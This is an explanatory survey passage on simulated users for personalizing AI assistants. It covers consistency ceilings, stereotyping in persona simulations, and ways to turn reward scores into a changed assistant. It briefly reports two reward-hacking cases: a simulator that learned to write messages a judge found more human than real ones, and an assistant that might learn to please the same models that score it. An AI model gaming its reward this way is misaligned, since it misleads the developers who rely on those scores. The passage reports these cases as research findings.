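A simulated user can't reach 100% agreement if people don't always agree with themselves. Suppose that Ruta has a settled preference on every pair, but each time she chooses, there is a probability ε that she picks the other answer by accident. She repeats an earlier choice if she slips both times or neither time:

$$c = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

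With ε = 0.1, she repeats 82% of her choices. A simulation that always predicts her settled preference will match 90% of her recorded choices, because it is wrong only when she slips. No simulation can do better, because her slips are unpredictable in this example. This limit is higher than the repeat rate because the simulation never slips, while she can slip on either of the two occasions she makes a choice.

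Solving for the highest possible agreement, *a*, gives:

$$a = 1-\varepsilon = \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

This formula assumes that a slip is equally likely on every pair. Real people probably hesitate more over some pairs than others, which lowers the limit. Suppose Ruta always makes the same choice on 64% of pairs and picks at random on the remaining 36%. She still repeats 82% of her choices (64% plus half of 36%), but now the best simulation also reaches only 82%. In general, the limit lies somewhere between the repeat rate and the value from the formula:

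| Share of choices that a person repeats | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|
| 60% | 60–72% |
| 70% | 70–82% |
| 82% | 82–90% |
| 90% | 90–95% |

Users' inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain the results on PersonalRewardBench. If it limited agreement to 58%, users would repeat only 51–58% of their choices when asked again, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. P-GenRM, the judge trained on many users' choices, reached 68% on the PRISM part, so the limit there must be at least about 68%, well above the 54–58% that prompted judges reached.

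The calculation covers only accidental errors. If Ruta always approved of flattering feedback when she was in a hurry, her repeat rate and the simulation's agreement could both be high, even though she would reject the same feedback if she read it properly.

### How consistent people are in practice

Researchers can measure how often people repeat their own judgments by asking them the same questions twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 821 judgments from 87 people, who compared two assistant answers and could call one "much better" or "slightly better". Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same answers again without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on the "much better" ones.

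That decision removes noise, but it also makes the test easier, much as keeping only a judge's confident verdicts does. Ruta may have a slight but real preference for two sentences over three. Ten people are too few to set a limit for anyone else, and they may have repeated their choices after three days partly because they remembered them.

Larger studies have measured consistency on surveys. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) simulated more than 1,000 Americans, each from the transcript of a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer. Participants took the same surveys and experiments twice, at least two weeks apart. According to *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), such simulations matched participants' answers on the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as consistently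 as participants matched their own.

If people repeated 82% of their answers, a ratio of 85% means the simulations got about 70% of the answers right, not 85%. The ratio is also a poor measure of how close a simulation is to perfect. For questions with two options and the accidental slips described above, random guessing would score 50/82, or 61%, while a perfect simulation would score 90/82, or 110%. Many survey questions have more than two options, so the figures would differ, but a score of 100% would still not mean the simulation was perfect. A two-hour interview also provides far more information than most assistants have about their users.

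*Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides similar data for digital twins, which are simulations of individual survey participants. Its 2,058 American participants answered more than 500 questions over four rounds. The last round repeated 17 earlier tasks, 16 on common biases in reasoning and one on prices. Researchers can use the repeated answers to compare a twin's errors with the person's own inconsistency, but the tasks don't involve choosing between an assistant's answers.

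Even the word "accuracy" can mean something different in this research. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which reports 19 studies with these twins, measures how close the twin's answer *t* is to the person's answer *h*:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{|t-h|}{\text{range of the scale}}$$

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, a twin that answered 4 to everything would average 71% with no information about them. This figure is unrelated to GPT-4's 73% on PRISM, although the two are close.

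For this reason, *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also measure correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers too. A twin that always answers 4 gets no credit on that measure.

The developer of Ruta's assistant could measure how consistent users are by occasionally showing them a pair of answers they had already compared. Seven comparisons are too few to estimate how often Ruta would repeat a choice, but one repeated comparison from each of 1,000 users would give the average across users to within about 3 percentage points. The developer would then know how much of the simulation's disagreement with users could be due to the users' inconsistency.

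## Simulated users reduced to group stereotypes

An agreement figure shows how often a simulation is wrong, but not whether its errors follow a pattern. If a language-model judge has little information about Ruta beyond her age, job and country, it can fill the gaps with whatever it associates with Lithuanian chemistry teachers. Its errors are then biased in one direction, and an assistant trained on its verdicts will acquire the same bias.

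### Stereotyping and flattening

Stereotyping exaggerates what is typical of a group. Flattening gives the group's members too little variety. Suppose people rate from 0 to 10 how much chemistry they want in an answer to a health question. A simulation could make either error without the other:

| | Chemistry teachers' average | Everyone else's average | Standard deviation among teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
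| Real people | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Stereotyping only | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Flattening only | 6 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 8 | 5 | 0.5 |

Stereotyping alone triples the gap between teachers and everyone else, but some simulated teachers still want little chemistry. Flattening alone gets the average right but leaves out teachers who, like Ruta, want much less chemistry than their colleagues.

### The judge that knows only the group

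Suppose 60% of chemistry teachers who ask about magnesium and leg cramps prefer answer A, which explains how magnesium acts on muscle. The other 40%, including Ruta, prefer answer B, a plain paragraph on the evidence. A judge that knows only the user's job picks A with probability *q*. Its expected agreement with the teachers is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

Agreement is highest when *q* is 1, so a judge in this position does best by always picking A. It then agrees with teachers 60% of the time and is wrong about every teacher who prefers B. A developer who selects the judge with the highest agreement will pick this one.

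The judge could instead pick A at random 60% of the time, or it could use evidence about each teacher. The last row of this table assumes evidence good enough to identify anyone's preference 75% of the time:

| Judge | Agreement with teachers who prefer A | Agreement with teachers who prefer B | Overall | Share of verdicts for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks A | 100% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Picks A at random 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
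| Uses evidence about each teacher | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |

Random picking restores the correct proportions but lowers overall agreement. Evidence about the individual improves agreement and also brings the proportions close to correct.

Training amplifies the error. Suppose the judge's pick earns a reward of 1, the assistant starts out equally likely to write either answer, and β, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1. Training with the judge that always picks A raises the probability of A to 99.995% for every teacher. With the random judge, the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and training still raises the probability of A to 88%. The random verdicts vary as much as the teachers' tastes, but they don't help the assistant work out which teachers want B.

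Survey simulations show a similar imbalance. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulations were most reliable for people with common answer patterns, on questions where people differed little. They did worse for people with rare patterns and on questions that divided opinion.

### Where the errors come from

When a persona gives few details about a person, the model fills in the rest from its training text, which rarely identifies its authors. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone writing about blind people rather than from a blind person. A model prompted with that identity may therefore imitate what outsiders think of the group.

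One study tested this with 3,200 participants and 16 identities. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. Four models from 2023, including GPT-4, played the same identities. When the question was what it is like to be such a person in America, the study compared each model's answers with both groups' on six measures, making 24 comparisons per identity. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 of the comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive. Judging an assistant's answers may be closer to that task than to describing one's life, so the result may not apply to simulated users.

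The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text, but that explanation is incomplete. A model that learned its training text perfectly would express minority views as often as they appear there. The loss of variety must have a further cause, such as a judge that always returns the most likely verdict.

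Later tuning could be another cause. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, cite research in which RLHF made a model's outputs less diverse than supervised training did, but they do not claim this explains their own results. One of the four models from 2023 had been tuned on data without moralizing answers, and its responses were also less varied than people's.

An earlier study measured caricature in text by GPT-4. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, had the model write forum comments as 15 kinds of person. They counted a simulation as a caricature if it met two conditions:

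- **Individuation:** a classifier can tell the comments apart from those of an unspecified "person" on the same topic.
- **Exaggeration:** the comments resemble what the model writes for that persona when it has no topic, more than they resemble a response to the topic.

Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific questions. Non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. In one example, a simulated non-binary person wrote about identity when given the topic of computers. But the method compares the model's outputs only with one another, so it does not measure how far they are from what real people would write.

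### How much of an answer the profile decides

Newer studies make that comparison with survey data. In the General Social Survey, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles. In the models that *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested, political views explained 60–69%. For confidence in banks, they explained about 1.5% of the variation among people and up to 67% in a model.

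Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the two errors separately. They gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans, then compared the simulated answers with the real ones. These are the results on 14 questions about subjects such as climate and taxes, where 1 would match the real respondents:

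| Model | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Standard deviation within a party | Share of variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Qwen mostly stereotypes. It nearly doubles the gap between the parties but leaves almost normal variety within each. GPT-6.1-Sol exaggerates the gap and also understates the variety within each party, both more severely than either smaller model. Unlike the other two, it answered all of a person's questions at once, which may account for part of the difference.

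Suchecki and Florès simulated 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, giving the models each person's country, values and other attributes. They measured how much of the variation in 15 attitudes these profiles explained. In this table, the total variation among real respondents is 1. The last two columns are approximate because they are derived from shares that the researchers report.

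| | Variation explained by the profile | Variation among people with the same profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 0.19 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

Most of the variation in Gemini's answers is between profiles, whereas most of the variation in people's answers is between people with the same profile. A check of the overall spread would largely miss this, because Gemini's answers vary almost as much as people's in total. The simulated answers correlated with those of the person described at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. Even the best possible prediction from these profiles would reach only about 0.44, the square root of the share of variance in people's answers that lies between profiles (0.19).

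Leaving the most influential details out of the profile helps only partly. The models relied most on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. When Suchecki and Florès removed it, the next most influential detail took its place for 13 of the 15 attitudes. If a developer deletes Ruta's job from her profile, the judge may rely on her age or country instead.

Models sometimes understate differences between groups instead of exaggerating them. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that the median model reproduced 76% of 474 group differences in people's circumstances, such as their debts, but only 22% of 807 differences in attitudes. Many of the missing differences had shrunk towards zero, an error that the researchers also call flattening. A developer therefore can't correct for stereotyping by reducing every group difference by a fixed amount.

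### Simulated users in conversation

Questions about political attitudes may invite stereotypes more than questions about kettles do. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied tasks closer to an assistant's work. They took 5,000 real ChatGPT conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with an assistant.

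A language model described how each real or simulated user made requests, gave feedback and expressed themselves. Software sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters, and the researchers compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. Their main measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two distributions are identical:

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
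| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real users' messages | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.469 | 0.615 |

UserLM-8b's result may be too favourable because its training data overlaps with the test conversations. Many simulators also resembled one another. The divergence was below 0.10 for 30% of simulator pairs, but at least 0.246 between every simulator and real users.

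When Gemini simulated users with coding problems, it produced too few terse messages and blunt instructions, and too many thanks, greetings and compliments. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also describes simulated customers as wordier and more uniformly polite than real ones. These simulators underrepresent users like Ruta, who writes brisk questions and wants brisk answers.

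In a preliminary test on writing, a small Qwen model matched real users better before it was tuned as an assistant than after. This supports the idea that tuning narrows a model's range, though the test covered only one model. Mehri and colleagues simulated what users write, not which answers they prefer, so their figures do not measure how well the same models would simulate users' judgments.

### Remedies that only restore variety

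The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4. By then it was writing nonsense, and although its word sequences were more varied than people's, the meanings of its responses were still no more varied than people's.

Generating several answers for the same profile doesn't help much either. When Suchecki and Florès did this, the answers varied only 12% as much as those of real people who shared a profile.

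Randomness also makes simulated people inconsistent. Bang and colleagues tried raising the temperature, adding invented backstories and telling the model that real people hold mixed views. With Qwen, the simulated people's answers to repeated questions were only 33–59% as consistent as real people's answers ten days apart. A simulated Ruta of this kind might reject a list in one comparison and choose the same list in the next.

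Bang and colleagues instead give each simulated person a randomly drawn level of political interest, a set of values and some departures from the party line, all of which stay fixed for every question. They then adjust the answers to match published totals for each party. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs best reproduced the correlations between people's opinions, for both open models on all three surveys.

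Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, instead simulate many people with different attributes and weight their answers to match a real population's answers to some of a survey's questions. In the magnesium example, a simulated teacher who prefers A would get a weight of 0.6 and one who prefers B a weight of 0.4. On the remaining questions, the weighting improved on ordinary prompting by 41%. When Mehri and colleagues mixed two simulators at random, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, divergence from real users fell from 0.246 to 0.226 on coding and from 0.466 to 0.459 on writing.

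These methods can make a test population more realistic, but they add no information about any one person. A random departure from the party line is no more likely to match Ruta's views than those of another voter for her party. More detailed invented biographies have the same limit. *DeepPersona* brought simulated populations closer to real ones on the survey described earlier and 17% closer on a personality test, but its biographies do not describe real people.

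### Remedies that add information about the person

Real detail does help, though less than one might expect. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built the digital twins mentioned in the previous section by giving GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions. This table compares them with simpler simulations, using the measures of accuracy and correlation described there:

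| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved the correlation but did not significantly improve the accuracy. Suppose two people with the same demographics answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the 500 answers might answer 3 and 5. Every twin is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person gave the higher answer. The order matters more than the exact score when choosing between an assistant's answers, so the gain in correlation is the more relevant result.

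Even with all this detail, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of twins built only from demographics than to the participants' own answers. The model isn't the only obstacle, since a conventional prediction method trained on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question also had a correlation below 0.29. The 500 answers may contain little that helps predict answers to the new questions.

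A user's own choices between answers are more directly relevant than demographics. In the SynthesizeMe study, these choices raised agreement by a few points, while demographics did not help (53.9% on PRISM with them, 54.4% without). He et al. also found that a person's own examples worked better than other people's. These gains are small, but they make the simulation more accurate about the individual, which adding variety cannot do.

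Developers can also train a simulator on what real users write. Turing-RL, a method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trains a small Qwen model to write a user's next message from their earlier ones. A larger model sees the user's history, the real message and the simulated one, and scores from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. A score of 7 means that it strongly favours the simulated message. The reward for a score *s* is

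$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}$$

so a simulated message that the judge finds as convincing as the real one (*s* = 4) earns 0.5, and no message can earn more than 0.67. The researchers added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator had learned to write messages that the judge considered more human than the real ones.

The method was tested on PRISM participants and Reddit users who were not in the training data. People read a user's history and guessed which of two messages, one real and one simulated, the user had written, so 50% would mean they could not tell. On PRISM, they picked the method's simulated message 57% of the time, compared with 50% for messages from a simulator trained to reproduce the content of the real message. On Reddit, the figures were 50% and 52%, with no clear difference between them.

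A result above 50% may partly reflect a flaw in the simulator. The simulated messages may have fitted the histories better than the real ones because people sometimes write out of character. A simulator that never writes out of character would exaggerate what is typical of one person, much as a stereotype exaggerates what is typical of a group.

Turing-RL does use information about the individual, and it may well capture how someone writes. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the simulator chooses the answers the user would prefer. The simulator could imitate Ruta's clipped questions perfectly and still choose the answer about magnesium and muscle.

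## Turning the simulated score into a changed assistant

Even a simulation that predicted all of Ruta's choices would not by itself improve the answers she gets. The developer still has to use the simulation's scores or verdicts to change what the assistant writes, and there are several ways to do that. The method in the last row of the table doesn't use a simulated user.

| Route | What it needs | Cost for each user |
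|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | A score for any new answer | A training run and a separate set of parameters |
| Direct preference optimization | Pairs of answers with a simulated choice for each | A cheaper training run and a separate set of parameters |
| Best-of-*n* | A score for finished answers | No training of the assistant, but *n* answers to write and score for every question |
| Reward-guided decoding | A score for unfinished answers | No training of the assistant, but several scores for every token |
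| Past choices in the prompt | Recorded choices | A longer prompt |

Training a separate assistant for each user is the most expensive option, and Rezk and colleagues consider it infeasible for a large population. A developer can instead train one assistant on the verdicts of many simulated users, with information about the current user in its prompt. Each new user then adds only the cost of a longer prompt.

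### Training on simulated verdicts

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer that the assistant writes during training. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several answers to the same prompt:

1. The assistant writes a group of answers.
2. The simulated user gives each answer *k* a reward *R<sub>k</sub>*.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage *A<sub>k</sub>*, which measures how far the reward lies above or below the group's average.
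4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable, usually with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{sd}(R)}$$

If the simulated Ruta scores four answers 2, 4, 5 and 5, their advantages are −1.6, 0, 0.8 and 0.8. Scores of 4.2, 4.4, 4.5 and 4.5 would give the same advantages, so GRPO trains the assistant just as strongly when the scores are nearly equal. Small errors in the scores therefore distort training most on questions where Ruta hardly cares which answer she gets.

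Even a very patient person could not easily supply such scores. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* that showing someone one item changes their state before they see the next. They trained a simulator on a short-video platform's logs, froze it, and had it predict how a user with a given history would rate several items. A small model trained on these predicted ratings matched or beat much larger ones at picking the item that a user had preferred. That test covered recommendations of products and places, not an assistant's answers.

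Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only choices. The developer collects pairs of answers, has the simulated user pick one from each pair, and trains the assistant on these picks without a separate reward model. As Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) explain in *FSPO*, the method treats the change in an answer's probability as its score, β log(π/π<sub>ref</sub>). With that score, the Bradley-Terry loss for a simulated choice of *A* over *B* becomes

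$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

If training has doubled the probability of *A* and halved that of *B*, then with β = 0.1 the loss is 0.63, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers widens, so if the simulated user never contradicts itself, training keeps widening the gap. A variant called IPO sets a fixed target of 1/(2β) for the gap between the two logarithms. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so training stops once it has multiplied the odds of *A* against *B* by about 148.

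DPO takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the assistant writes no new answers during training. This also means that the simulated user never judges the changed assistant's answers unless the developer collects new pairs and repeats the process.

### Steering without training

Best-of-*n* leaves the assistant unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of its *n* answers:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}} \hat R_u(x, y_i)$$

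Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, measured how much this could gain on nine datasets of user-written texts. When they picked the answer most similar to the user's real text, similarity kept rising as *n* grew. When general reward models picked the answer, similarity levelled off almost immediately. They conclude that the assistant can already write well-personalized answers, and that the difficulty is finding them.

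The comparison overstates what a better reward model could achieve. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so one of 16 answers will resemble the user's text unusually closely by luck, and nobody could identify it without seeing that text.

Computation is another obstacle, since scoring the answers with an 8-billion-parameter reward model took about as much of it as writing them. Ma, Zhang and Zhao replaced that model with a network of 1–30 million parameters that reuses numbers the assistant computed while writing. The small network chose answers better than four general reward models did on all nine datasets, although an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data did better still. The researchers trained the network to predict overlap with the user's own words and mostly measured success the same way, so the results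 show closer imitation of the user's writing, which may not be what the user wants from an assistant.

Reward-guided decoding changes the answer while the assistant is writing it. At each step, the method takes the *k* most probable next tokens and picks the token *v* with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{score}(v) = \log\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_u(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the text so far, *r<sub>u</sub>* is the simulated user's score for continuing it with *v*, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Suppose an answer about vitamin D could begin with "Yes" (probability 0.6, user score 0.2) or "Evidence" (probability 0.3, user score 0.9). With λ = 0.5 the combined scores are −0.41 and −0.75, so the answer begins with "Yes". With λ = 2 they are −0.11 and 0.60, so it begins with "Evidence".

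Ruta has never compared single words, and most reward models learn only from finished answers, so the models' scores for a one-word answer may mean very little. Ma, Zhang and Zhao reduce this problem by steering the assistant only where it is uncertain about the next token. This achieved part of the gain from best-of-*n* with the compute needed to write one answer.

The simplest method is to put some of Ruta's past choices in the assistant's own prompt, without using the score. The developer can pick them at random or retrieve the ones most similar to her new question. This is called in-context learning, because the assistant adapts to the prompt without any change to its parameters.

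### Better ranking, same answers

Rezk and colleagues tested whether the reward models that best predict users' choices also produce the best guided assistants. They compared per-user models, including LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL, with global reward models and with examples in the prompt. They used three measures:

- **Ranking accuracy** is the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
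- **Policy accuracy** is the same share when the full decoding score, summed over all the tokens of each answer, does the ranking. The assistant does not write anything in this test.
- **Similarity to what the user wrote** compares the assistant's new text with the user's own text for the same task.

For summaries of Reddit posts, they fitted the reward models to 31 new users with 100 comparisons each. These are some of the results with the largest assistant, which has 1.7 billion parameters:

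| | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | not usable for guided decoding |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| A small network for each user | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Assistant without a reward model | – | 64.6% |

LoRe did well on both measures. Every other reward model that could guide the assistant made it worse at ranking the answers than it was unguided. A developer choosing by ranking accuracy alone would have picked PAL, which cannot guide decoding in this form.

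Rezk and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how closely ranking accuracy and policy accuracy agree on the order of methods. τ is 1 if the two measures order every pair of methods the same way, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Across three sizes of assistant, τ was 0.08–0.31. If there are no ties, the two measures agree on (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs, or 54–66%. These correlations are imprecise because they compare only about eight methods, and the true relationship could be considerably stronger.

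On PRISM, the global reward model ranked 77.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 52.8–74.3% for the per-user models. Those figures come from only one comparison for each of 139 users, because policy accuracy takes a lot of computation to measure. On all the test comparisons, the global model still did best, with 64.5% against 49.1–62.7%, but the gap was smaller.

The order of the models changed again on policy accuracy. PReF had been the best per-user model at ranking on the small test set, but its policy accuracy was only 57–59%. VPL had scored almost 10 points below the global model at ranking, but its policy accuracy was about the same (64–66%, compared with 64.5% for the global model). Kendall's τ on PRISM was 0.17–0.29.

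### What the assistant wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on answers somebody else wrote. To evaluate text the assistant writes itself, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from a dataset of researchers' abstracts and titles. The assistant writes a title for an abstract, and the test compares it with the researcher's own title.

Their main measure, ROUGE-1, counts shared words. Suppose a researcher wrote "Learning to rank with few labels" and the assistant wrote "Ranking with few labels". Three words match, which is three of the assistant's four and three of the researcher's six. Combining precision (0.75) and recall (0.5) into F1 gives 0.6, or 60 points. These are results for an assistant with 7 billion parameters:

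| | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or examples | – | – | 45.5 |
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 69.1% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 71.0% | 46.0 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 70.0% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 67.8% | 37.6 |
| Eight random examples | – | 74.7% | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved examples | – | – | 48.9 |

The global model's ranking accuracy was almost 20 points higher than LoRe's, but the titles produced with each were equally close to the researchers' own. Retrieved examples beat the best reward method by about 3 points. Across all methods and assistant sizes, ranking accuracy had a slightly negative correlation with ROUGE-1 (τ of −0.11 to −0.15), and policy accuracy did no better.

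Retrieved examples helped only the larger assistants. For assistants with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, the best reward methods outperformed retrieved examples by about 1.5 points. Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for assistants with at least 3 billion parameters, a small size by current standards.

Pref-LaMP's design may explain part of the gap between ranking and writing. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a reward model can often reject it for describing the wrong paper, without learning anything about the researcher's taste. That would explain how global models reached 85%.

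The ROUGE-1 scores are also suspiciously close. The global model, LoRe and a third reward model came within 0.05 points of one another at every size of assistant. Such different rewards are unlikely to produce the same improvement, so the improvement may come from the decoding procedure, with the rewards contributing almost nothing. If so, the study shows only that these rewards steered the assistant too weakly to matter, not that good rankings are useless for writing.

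### An assistant graded by its own reward model

Earlier studies of reward-guided decoding had reported large improvements. Rezk and colleagues think these came from a circular test, in which researchers guided the assistant with a reward model and then used the same reward model to grade the result. They repeated that test on Pref-LaMP with the 7-billion-parameter assistant:

| | Guided title scored above the unguided one, by the same reward model | Change in ROUGE-1 |
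|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 99.9% | +0.5 |
| GenARM, a global model trained to score single tokens | 99.8% | −0.3 |
| LoRe | 73.7% | +0.5 |
| PReF | 55.5% | +0.4 |

Guidance improved nearly every title according to the global reward model, but it hardly changed how similar the titles were to the researchers' own. GenARM's ratings were almost the same for titles that had become slightly less similar.

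Such a win rate can be high even if the assistant has not improved. Suppose a developer uses best-of-16 with a reward model that assigns scores at random. The selected answer has the highest of 16 random scores, so it will outscore a new, randomly scored answer 16 times out of 17, which is a 94% win rate.

A second reward model would remove this circularity, though it could make the same errors as the first. Text the user wrote, or the user's own rating, is a better check because nobody used it to guide the answer.

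### How far the result extends

Rezk and colleagues used reward models with at most half a billion parameters, and larger ones might steer better. Titles are also too short to show many of the preferences that matter to Ruta, such as whether to mention mixed evidence. ROUGE-1 gives a good title a low score if its words differ from those of the researcher's actual title. It may also favour retrieved examples, because a researcher's earlier titles on the same topic are likely to share words with the new one. However, with the 7-billion-parameter assistant, retrieved examples also came first on a measure of similarity in meaning, by about 1.5 points.

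The study also covers decoding, and full training might use the same scores better, though there is little evidence on this. Ma and colleagues, who built Personalized RewardBench, tested best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. They report that with both methods, accuracy on their benchmark tracked the quality of the resulting answers more closely than accuracy on other benchmarks did. How well ranking accuracy predicts the quality of an assistant's answers may therefore depend partly on which comparisons the test includes. Nobody seems to have replied directly to Rezk and colleagues.

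### Practice conversations

A simulated user can also write the user's messages in a conversation, and training then rewards the assistant for how the whole conversation turns out. The assistant can learn to ask a question early if that leads to a better result.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, October 2026) argues that ordinary assistants make poor practice partners because they are too cooperative. In a set of customer-service tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and 82–84% of the time when leading commercial models played the user.

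They therefore trained a simulator for the purpose in three stages:

1. A model with 9 billion parameters learns to write the user's next message in real conversations.
2. It learns to write a private thought before each message, from reports in which people explained why they had sent a message and what they thought of the reply.
3. Reinforcement learning teaches it 13 habits of real users, such as adding requirements one by one or refusing to clarify a request.

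Phan and colleagues then froze the simulator and trained an agent against it with GRPO. They tested the agent in eight environments with nine other simulated users. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for an agent that had practised with GPT-5.5, and scored higher with all nine users. In another version, a coaching model read the simulator's private thoughts and wrote advice on each of the agent's replies. Training then gave more weight to the parts of a reply that fit the advice, which raised the average to 31.1.

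The comparison of trained agents involved no real users. A study with a similar design suggests why that matters. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another had learned from the messages of real ChatGPT users. Two language models scored the conversations from 0 to 100, and 283 people compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks:

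| Assistant | Score with the role-playing simulator | Score with the simulator trained on real messages | Preferred by people over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with the role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator and by 12 points with one not used in training, but people liked the assistant no better than before. The gain with unfamiliar simulators that Phan and colleagues report therefore does not guarantee a gain with people. One difference favours *MIMESIS*. In the study by Suh and colleagues, the models that scored the final conversations had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant could have learned to produce responses that those models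 score highly. Phan and colleagues instead rewarded task completion.

Personas made the role-playing simulator more useful. On a benchmark of real requests, the untrained assistant met 51.1% of the criteria. This rose to 57.7% after practice with a role-playing simulator given random personas, such as an impatient user, and to 61.5% after practice with the simulator trained on real messages. Using a larger model as the simulator brought a significant improvement only when that model was trained on real messages.

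The simulators in *MIMESIS* and in the study by Suh and colleagues represent users in general, so the assistant learns to handle vague or impatient people, but Ruta would get the same assistant as everyone else.

### When users rate their own answers

Few studies have asked people to judge an assistant that learned from simulated users and then adapted to the people judging it. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, using an assistant that offers help unprompted. They trained it on the simulated daily lives of 1,000 personas. To adapt it to a real user, they compute the difference between its internal activity when processing the user's feedback and when processing a suggestion the user rejected. The system then adds the resulting direction to the assistant's activity from then on.

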